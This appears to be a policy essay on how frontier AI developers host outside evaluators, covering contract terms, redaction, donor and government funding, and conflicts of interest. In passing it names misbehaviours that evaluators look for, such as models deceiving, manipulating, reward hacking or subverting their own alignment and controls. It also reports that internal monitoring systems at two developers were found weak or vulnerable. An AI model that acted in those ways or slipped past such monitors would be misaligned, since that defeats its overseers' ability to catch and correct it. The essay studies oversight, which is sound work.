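Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It is unclear whether Anthropic pays SecureBio or what Anthropic may withhold from its reports.

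The work with Accenture is the most commercial of the three. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads it, and Anthropic says the tasks are testing and attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest $1 billion or more, but this is for building capacity, so it is unclear what fee, if any, Anthropic pays for a particular evaluation, or who would decide on redactions.

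Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, including Anthropic's. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could probably lose Anthropic's business without much harm. But Arthur Andersen could probably have lost Enron's business without much harm too, and it still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

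### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It also sets out protocols for choosing the scope, resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

Transluce has given the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December on whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task). Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member involved and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

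Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If it finds something alarming in one, it can tell OpenAI's executives and board committee but not the public.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI approved or declined. Its staff say the access is not comparable to an employee's.

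Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people working inside OpenAI for four months will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Under Apollo's publication terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo.

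At OpenAI, Apollo works under stricter rules about employees than METR does at Anthropic. It may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against publishing hearsay, and Apollo can report any refusal to confirm. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This second rule is harder to defend, because an employee with a safety concern would struggle to raise it with Apollo in private.

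METR plans two assessments at OpenAI, again without taking a fee. In the first, an alignment assessment, it will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities, but OpenAI selected the run, and the two agreed limits on access and resources. The second, agreed only preliminarily, would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. OpenAI's general protocols cover publication, but it is unclear what OpenAI could redact from METR's reports.

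Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will instead use the company's own software to monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and the description supports that reading. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. It is unclear what OpenAI pays Goodfire, or who decides which lessons Goodfire publishes.

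### The White House accord

While these agreements were taking shape, six companies promised to have an external auditor. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

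- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives reports from both the internal and external auditors.

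The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories initially set no dates. On 6 December 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are to form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the same day. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then.

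An auditor hired on time may have no minimum standards to check for its first month. The companies also set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If they do fulfil them, a few narrow pilots lasting weeks or months can count as the external layer.

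Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and an auditor might even review controls that it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' quality. As chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, Desai would gain if companies had to use accredited firms. The criticism of the accord is still right, although accreditation in cybersecurity or privacy may be little evidence that a firm can detect a deceptive model.

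### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum had already tried to fill part of this gap. At its launch in 2025, it published AEF-1, which sets minimum standards of access, independence and transparency for third-party evaluations. METR used AEF-1 for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 set out five broader conditions for embedded evaluators. Several signatories run or work for evaluators, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so they were partly proposing terms for their own future contracts. Others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had no such obvious stake. All signed in a personal capacity.

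Among Anthropic's evaluators, METR comes closest to the letter's standard of independence, which includes full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Transluce takes no money, but the ban on results about internal models limits its editorial control. Accenture probably fails the standard because of its wider partnership with Anthropic. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers also fits poorly with being an independent evaluator.

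The signatories also want several evaluators covering a range of priority risks. OpenAI has more evaluators than Anthropic, but its first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Anthropic's evaluators cover a wider range of risks because they include a specialist in biological risk.

The two companies differ more on transparency. The signatories accept redaction only if it is limited in time and protects critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's fixed redaction categories for METR are fairly close to this, but OpenAI's right to request the removal of "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is much wider. OpenAI does better on another part of the same condition, because Transluce can take its concerns directly to the board committee.

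Anthropic also comes closer to the signatories' standard on access, which is that outside assessors should have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four outside assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

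Neither company has clearly met the signatories' condition on retaliation, which calls for protection against lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so OpenAI may be deciding how much access to give Transluce next time while Transluce is writing its first report.

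### FrontierMath and late disclosure

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard, original mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it under a contract that kept its funding secret, and Epoch did not disclose the funding at the time. The best models could then solve about 2% of the problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%, and Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's funding to its paper the same day.

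In January 2025 Epoch's leaders said that their contract had barred them from disclosing their partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and admitted that they should have insisted on being more open. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back. It had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was the funder.

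There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement or that its money made any problem easier. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but both the model version and the test conditions differed from those behind OpenAI's announced score. The damage came from the timing, because for six weeks people who relied on FrontierMath as an independent test had no reason to ask what the sponsor could see. By the time they could ask, the headline score was already public.

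The embedded contracts of 2026 are better on disclosure. Transluce and Apollo described their terms before they had any results, and both kept the right to explain how the limits in those terms affected their findings. Readers can therefore discount a report for the restrictions it discloses, which they could not do with the first FrontierMath results.

### Arguments for and against hosting evaluators

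Developers argue that much of the expertise needed for a good evaluation exists only inside their companies, and ARC's experience in 2023 supports this. Getting a model to perform near its limits is a research problem, and an outsider who does it badly may declare a dangerous model safe. An evaluator working beside the people who trained the model can ask them what went wrong and study versions that never reach the public.

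The companies' second argument is confidentiality. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but that trusted outsiders can examine the evidence and report their conclusions. This argument is reasonable for dangerous information but less convincing for information that is only valuable to competitors, where the company's commercial interest can conflict with the public's interest in knowing the risk.

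Contracts are also quick to arrange. OpenAI reached its first agreements about two months after Altman's pledge, much sooner than a legislature could have created a licensed profession. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. People writing those standards could therefore learn from early pilots, provided the evaluators publish what hampered them.

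Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this kind of evaluation can work in private. Auditors in other fields use accepted methods to check precise claims, but companies rarely make such claims about losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to test them. Standards develop when many experts can criticise the same evidence. If a few evaluators see it privately and publish only their judgement, the rest of the field has little to learn from. This is a serious objection to redacting evidence, but not to embedding evaluators who can publish it.

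Amodei and Anthropic both draw a comparison with banking, where regulators place supervisors inside the largest banks, and Anthropic presents METR's team as something similar. Gyges criticises the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority seems to defeat the comparison, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Embedding METR can still be useful, since METR has already published findings that Anthropic's public report obscured.

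### Who can enforce the terms

If OpenAI withheld transcripts that it had promised to Transluce in their contract, Transluce could complain to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, and could report the refusal. Customers or members of the public who relied on Transluce's report would ordinarily have no such rights, because they are not parties to the contract.

Evaluators owe enforceable duties mainly to the developer. The developer could plausibly sue over leaked secrets, while the public would struggle to hold an evaluator liable for a careless report. This makes an evaluator's reputation important, but it also encourages evaluators to be cautious about publishing anything the developer might call confidential.

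The developer's own directors receive the fullest account of an evaluation. OpenAI's board committee will read Transluce's unredacted findings, and the accord's signatories promised that their external auditors would report to a similar committee. This provides accountability because directors can demand changes that an evaluator cannot. But if a warning is redacted, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee ignored it.

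The public mostly receives the evaluator's conclusions and a description of what the evaluator could not see or publish. This can embarrass a company whose claims are wrong, but it does not compel the company to act. Until Illinois begins to require annual audits in 2028, an American developer that dislikes its evaluator's reports can generally let the agreement lapse. The evaluator can then tell the public what happened, if the contract allows it.

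## Evaluators funded by donors

Donors pay METR's staff, so METR can assess Anthropic and OpenAI without charging them, and neither company can threaten to withhold a fee. Donors can still decline to renew a grant, and the mapping study of system cards found that the same few donors fund many of the evaluators.

### How grants reach evaluators

The simplest way for donors to fund an evaluator is a grant from a single foundation. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit. In March it had given Epoch $2.74 million specifically to track data centres. Grants for a specific project give the donor more influence over what the recipient studies.

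In a donor collaborative, several donors consider the same proposals and back some of them together. The Audacious Project, housed at the conference organiser TED, brings together donors such as the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, who give mostly to causes unrelated to AI. In 2024 it raised about $38 million for Canary, a project by METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*.

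Pooled philanthropic funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, collect money from many people and choose the recipients for them. An evaluator then has to convince the fund's staff instead of each donor. (The AI Safety Fund is a different kind of pool because developers have paid into it too.)

Individuals also give directly or through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 this way in January 2025. METR's *Why donate?* explains that most of its gifts from the general public go through a donation platform that passes them on in batches without restrictions. These donors therefore cannot attach conditions.

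### METR's income

In late 2025 METR had three main lines of work: assessing companies' risks, measuring what models can do, and testing systems that monitor them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each could use around $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. By August 2026 METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. These commitments may cover several years, so they can't be compared directly with the estimate for 2026. The UK AI Security Institute is still much better funded than METR.

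METR refuses money from AI companies and donations made or directed by their employees. Its rule on employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Few outsiders would have called METR independent if employees of the companies it assessed had provided 49% of its money. The stricter rule also costs METR more than it would have a few years ago, because many employees of AI companies have become rich from their shares.

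METR accepts free tokens from developers and describes the amount as significant. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and thinks those METR receives are worth many millions of dollars. METR also uses them for general research, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt much more than a single evaluation.

Some of METR's money comes from governments. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

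METR needs much of its money to compete for staff. Barnes argues that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR needs researchers who could otherwise work for those developers. It has to compete with the developers' salaries, which have risen enormously.

### Epoch AI and AVERI

Epoch AI depends far more on one donor. Its *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, and those with stated amounts total about $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, about 96% of that total. Without the large grant of October 2026, its share would still be 92%. The list leaves out Epoch's earnings from paid work, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is somewhat lower.

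Epoch also works for the companies whose models it tests. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and in 2026 it audited the data in FrontierMath for OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests in AI and semiconductor shares, arguing that they will pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible way to hedge a budget, but readers of an Epoch report on a company's progress may reasonably want to know whether Epoch owns shares in that company.

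The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that promotes auditing and develops standards for it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026. Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that AVERI had by then raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Its donors included Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom and the investor Geoff Ralston, who also gives to METR. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provided a majority of the money and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered free use of their models.

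Unlike METR, AVERI has taken donations from current employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be their motive. AVERI does not intend to become a regular auditor, which gives it less opportunity to favour their employers, but it helps write the rules for auditors. Its staff contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum standard, and AVERI plans a more demanding one. Employee donors who own shares in a developer would have a financial interest in how demanding that standard is. The AI Underwriting Company, another donor, would also have a financial interest in this, as it insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check.

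### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR published its assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

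They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, so METR did not have the full editorial control that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for. Anthropic used neither power, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording after its feedback but none of their conclusions. They had started work before Anthropic agreed to give METR employee-like access, and they expected different terms in future.

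Anthropic allowed an unflattering review to be published, as it had in May, when METR criticised the previous risk report. Readers cannot tell how often companies do this, because they see only the reviews that companies allow. METR's researchers had also found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI.

This record is weaker evidence about donors' influence, because METR's donors may welcome criticism of AI companies. People who give money because they fear an AI catastrophe might be more likely to renew a grant to an evaluator that finds danger. Donor funding could therefore bias an evaluator towards alarm, rather than towards reassurance as payment by developers would. METR's agreement that the risk was low is evidence against this. Its 2025 randomised trial is too, because it found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped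 them. Donors worried about rapid AI progress are unlikely to have wanted that result.

### The dispute over effective altruist money

Effective altruism is a movement whose followers try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, and they funded research on its risks when few others would. Critics of the evaluators object to this outlook and to the movement's close ties with AI companies.

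In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces connections among the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the members, previously worked for OpenAI and then for Longview Philanthropy. A METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman makes a few exceptions, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

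Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that in turn funded the evaluators of oil companies. Most would probably be suspicious. The comparison is imperfect because an oil investor gains when the public underestimates the harm from oil, while donors to AI safety have spent heavily on people who warn that AI is dangerous. A closer parallel would be an investor in one oil company who paid for research into the industry's pollution. The investor might want the truth and still hope the research showed that rival companies polluted more.

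Gyges claims more specifically that METR's money is not independent of Anthropic. According to Gyges, the main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient also funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off in 2023. METR has since mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, but Gyges reports that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. If this was part of the $71 million, it was about a seventh of the total. Gyges suspects that Coefficient tacitly meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

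Some defenders reply that wealthy donors have already transferred their shares to charitable vehicles, an answer that Bak-Coleman anticipates. These donors no longer gain personally when the shares rise, but the charity has more to give away, so its staff and grantees keep a financial interest in the company's success.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, while others attacked individuals at METR for their links to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended.

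AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason to hire them, but it does not justify having them assess a former employer soon after leaving. Replacing METR would not necessarily remove the conflicts of interest either. Elon Musk suggested an alternative in which American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but this would put direct competitors in charge.

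### METR's conflict-of-interest test

METR's own policy offers a way to judge these complaints. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should list every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment, imagine publishing the full details, and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the result. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

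In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. METR disclosed this but still answered "No" to the relevant question in AEF-1, because the question covers only people who work for the developer and the evaluating organisation at the same time. A reasonable reader would surely trust that person's judgement less, and heavy redactions made it hard to check that judgement against the evidence.

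The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. METR had announced the hire and named OpenAI as his previous employer in its progress report. But the AEF-1 checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report* did not mention his previous job, so someone who read only that report would not have known about it. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

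These gaps would be fairly easy to close. AEF-1 could include questions about recent employers, consulting and job offers. METR could also adopt a rule that Bak-Coleman cites from American heart specialists. Under that rule, an expert with a relevant commercial tie can join the discussion of a guideline but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. METR would still benefit from that person's knowledge, but others would draw the conclusions.

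METR wrote the test about staff, so it is harder to apply to donors. Someone who learned that investors in Anthropic had indirectly provided a seventh of METR's new money might trust its work on Anthropic a little less. Whether that loss of trust would be "material" depends partly on whether those investors could influence the work, and neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges identifies a case of a donor changing a finding. But Bak-Coleman's main point is about legitimacy, and it holds even if every finding is honest. An evaluator meant to reassure the public has to look independent to people who don't already know and trust its staff.

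### When grants end

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, published by Stan in September 2026, describes another way donors depend on AI companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such philanthropy, which Stan put at $40 billion a year, depended on two companies selling shares to the public.

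If that forecast is right, evaluators will have the most money when AI shares are high. A crash could reduce their grants just as developers came under pressure to cut spending on safety. Epoch's own investments would also fall. An evaluator funded this way needs reserves, or donors whose wealth comes from other industries. METR has some donors of this kind, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation.

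Long commitments also help. The research nonprofit FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that one benefit of having several funders committed for years is being able to survive changes in the funding environment. Such grants also protect an evaluator's findings. A donor who has promised five years of general support has little means of punishing an unwelcome report in the first year, and may no longer object to it by the time the grant is up for renewal. An evaluator with a one-year grant has to think about renewal almost from the start.

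### To whom donor-funded evaluators answer

A donor-funded evaluator answers legally to its board, which must ensure that it serves its charitable purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general can intervene if a charity misuses its money, but they do not check the quality of its AI evaluations. In practice the evaluator also answers to its largest donors, who can demand progress reports and decide whether to give again.

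Donors probably have more influence over which questions evaluators study than over the answers. They paid for Canary because they wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, and Epoch received money specifically to track data centres. If no large donor cares about a particular risk, nobody has to pay for testing it, and members of the public who worry about it have no one to appeal to.

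## Evaluators funded or run by governments

Governments also pay for evaluation, so people can ask their representatives to fund work on risks that no donor will support. Governments fund evaluation in three ways. Britain and the United States employ their own testers. The European AI Office contracted an outside evaluator, METR, for the specific task of advising it on loss of control. Britain also gives grants to companies and researchers who develop new methods, hoping that a market for evaluation will grow.

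A government can supervise its own testers closely and show them secrets, but it has to build the expertise itself. Contracting lets it hire that expertise and still specify the work, though this takes more coordination. Grants leave recipients freer to experiment and to repeat each other's tests, but officials then know less about how each test was made.

### The British and American institutes

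The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million but gave no period. If ministers spread the additional money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year in total.

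The American evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

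Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 financial year, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

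Many people in Washington want to spend more on the centre. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked for full funding of NIST's work on AI in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). OpenAI also asked policymakers for more money for the centre. A draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. On 25 June a House committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In November the centre's allocation was still $10 million. If Congress authorised more, it would still have to vote separately to provide the money.

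Neither the British institute nor the American centre can compel a developer to hand over a model. Both rely on voluntary agreements, and the British institute is not a regulator. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In 2026 a White House executive order asked developers for early access to their models. The bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would have the American centre support the "voluntary adoption" of testing standards.

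The two institutes therefore depend on developers' goodwill much as METR does. They probably get more of it, because a company has more to lose by refusing a government than by refusing a nonprofit. But a developer could still stop cooperating after a harsh report without breaking any law.

### Britain's grants for assurance

Britain announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025. "Assurance" here means producing evidence that an AI system works as it should, and includes testing and auditing. According to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the fund is for research, prototypes, pilot projects and new methods, especially methods that would still work on highly capable systems. It concentrates on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy and is meant to complement the AI Security Institute's work on the most serious risks. It is unclear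 which projects the fund has paid for.

The institute also makes grants through its £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for research on topics such as preventing AI misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund could support 25 projects at the maximum award. A grant of that size would help a university group but would not cover the running costs of an evaluator the size of METR.

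Thurnherr and colleagues see grants partly as insurance against budget cuts, which could end testing if one public institute did all of it. They want governments to help build a private sector that could continue the work. They suggest that governments accredit evaluators, publish free testing tools and take on some of evaluators' legal liability for a few years. They also propose that a public institute negotiate access to models on private evaluators' behalf. Such help could matter more than the grants, since an evaluator with public money still needs a developer to give it access.

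### How other industries divide the work

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine existing systems of inspection and audit to find out when governments do the inspecting themselves. Eight were American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, the rating of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

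They divided an audit into three steps, which are developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of all three when an industry was "critical". Stein and colleagues use this word for a combination of four things:

- people outside the industry could suffer serious harm;
- the risks are uncertain;
- checking a company's claims is expensive;
- the auditor has to see sensitive information.

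Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominated the market, probably in part because there was less to inspect. In aviation, they are heavily involved at every step. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government oversees the auditors.

Stein and colleagues use this to derive a procedure for choosing who tests AI systems. If a test is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. If not, the government should choose an auditor with the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that look for severe risks and require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle most audits of a company's management and security, along with standard benchmarks.

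Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows how governments divide the work, but not whether they divide it well. Their sample includes credit ratings, which private agencies produce with little public involvement, and those agencies failed badly before 2008. The scores for AI are also too uncertain to support firm conclusions. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages criticality with other features of the industry, nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could be close to either.

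To estimate how many staff a public body would need, Stein and colleagues counted the public employees who worked on audits in each industry. They then scaled these counts to the American AI industry's estimated 2024 revenue of $25 billion.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
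| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. But the scaling multiplies the nuclear figure by more than 30 and divides the medical one by at least six, so the result depends heavily on the method. Revenue is also a poor measure of workload, because a company can double its sales without having twice as many models to test.

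The number of tests gives a better estimate of the staff needed. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. An institute covering four threats at each of five developers would need 240 people if it had a separate team of 12 for every combination, or 48 if one team per threat could visit the developers in turn. Several developers often release models within weeks of each other, so the larger number is more realistic. The British institute, with more than 100 technical staff, falls between the two, while the American centre could not afford even the smaller team on $10 million a year.

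### Sorting tests by who should develop them

Thurnherr and colleagues adapted this approach to the narrower question of who should develop a test, as opposed to who should run it. They announce nine criteria in their memo but describe eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise needed to understand it, the secrecy of the information, how urgently a test is needed, and whether the test's developer has a strong incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

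A government chooses who should develop a test in two steps. It first rules out anyone who lacks the necessary skills, money, security clearance or access. Among those left, it looks for whoever could produce a good test fastest and is independent enough given the severity of the risk. A developer with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could detect a bad test.

Tests for a single class of risk, such as biological misuse, should not all go to one kind of evaluator. Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon requires rare expertise, deep access to the model to draw out its full capabilities, and possibly classified information. Hardly anyone outside government meets all these conditions, and the potential harm makes independence essential, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign this test to public institutes.

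Thurnherr and colleagues reach a different answer for tests of whether a model helps novices use information that is already public. They want governments to fund several outside groups, because a model could help in many ways that are hard to predict. They would also consider requiring developers to create tests that others can verify. The usual method is an uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a task with the model's help. It needs biologists but probably no classified material, and no special access unless the developer plans to release the model's weights.

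A government institute has little reason to use its scarce staff to develop a benchmark of legal questions for a model that helps office workers. Many lawyers could write the questions, and the work would require no security clearance and only ordinary customer access to the model. Wrong answers could cost someone money but would be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and anyone could check the benchmark by rerunning it. A private firm could develop it, as could even the AI company if it published the questions and scoring.

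These examples are easy to sort because most of the criteria agree, but the memo gives no weights for cases where the criteria conflict. If a new danger appeared suddenly, urgency would favour whoever could develop a test fastest, which might be the AI company with the largest conflict of interest. The clearest recommendation, to keep the most dangerous biological tests inside government, also assumes that a public institute can get deep access to the model, which in Britain and the United States still requires the company's consent.

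Merlin Stein worked on both the memo and the earlier comparison, so neither is independent support for the other. The memo's many contributors also included staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could both benefit if governments funded more outside evaluators. This does not make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to judge the memo by its criteria rather than by its number of contributors.

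### Authority, secrets and answerability

A government evaluator's greatest potential advantage is legal authority. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards, which a carmaker cannot escape by ending a contract. A private AI evaluator would have such authority only if a legislature granted it, and so far neither of the two institutes has it either.

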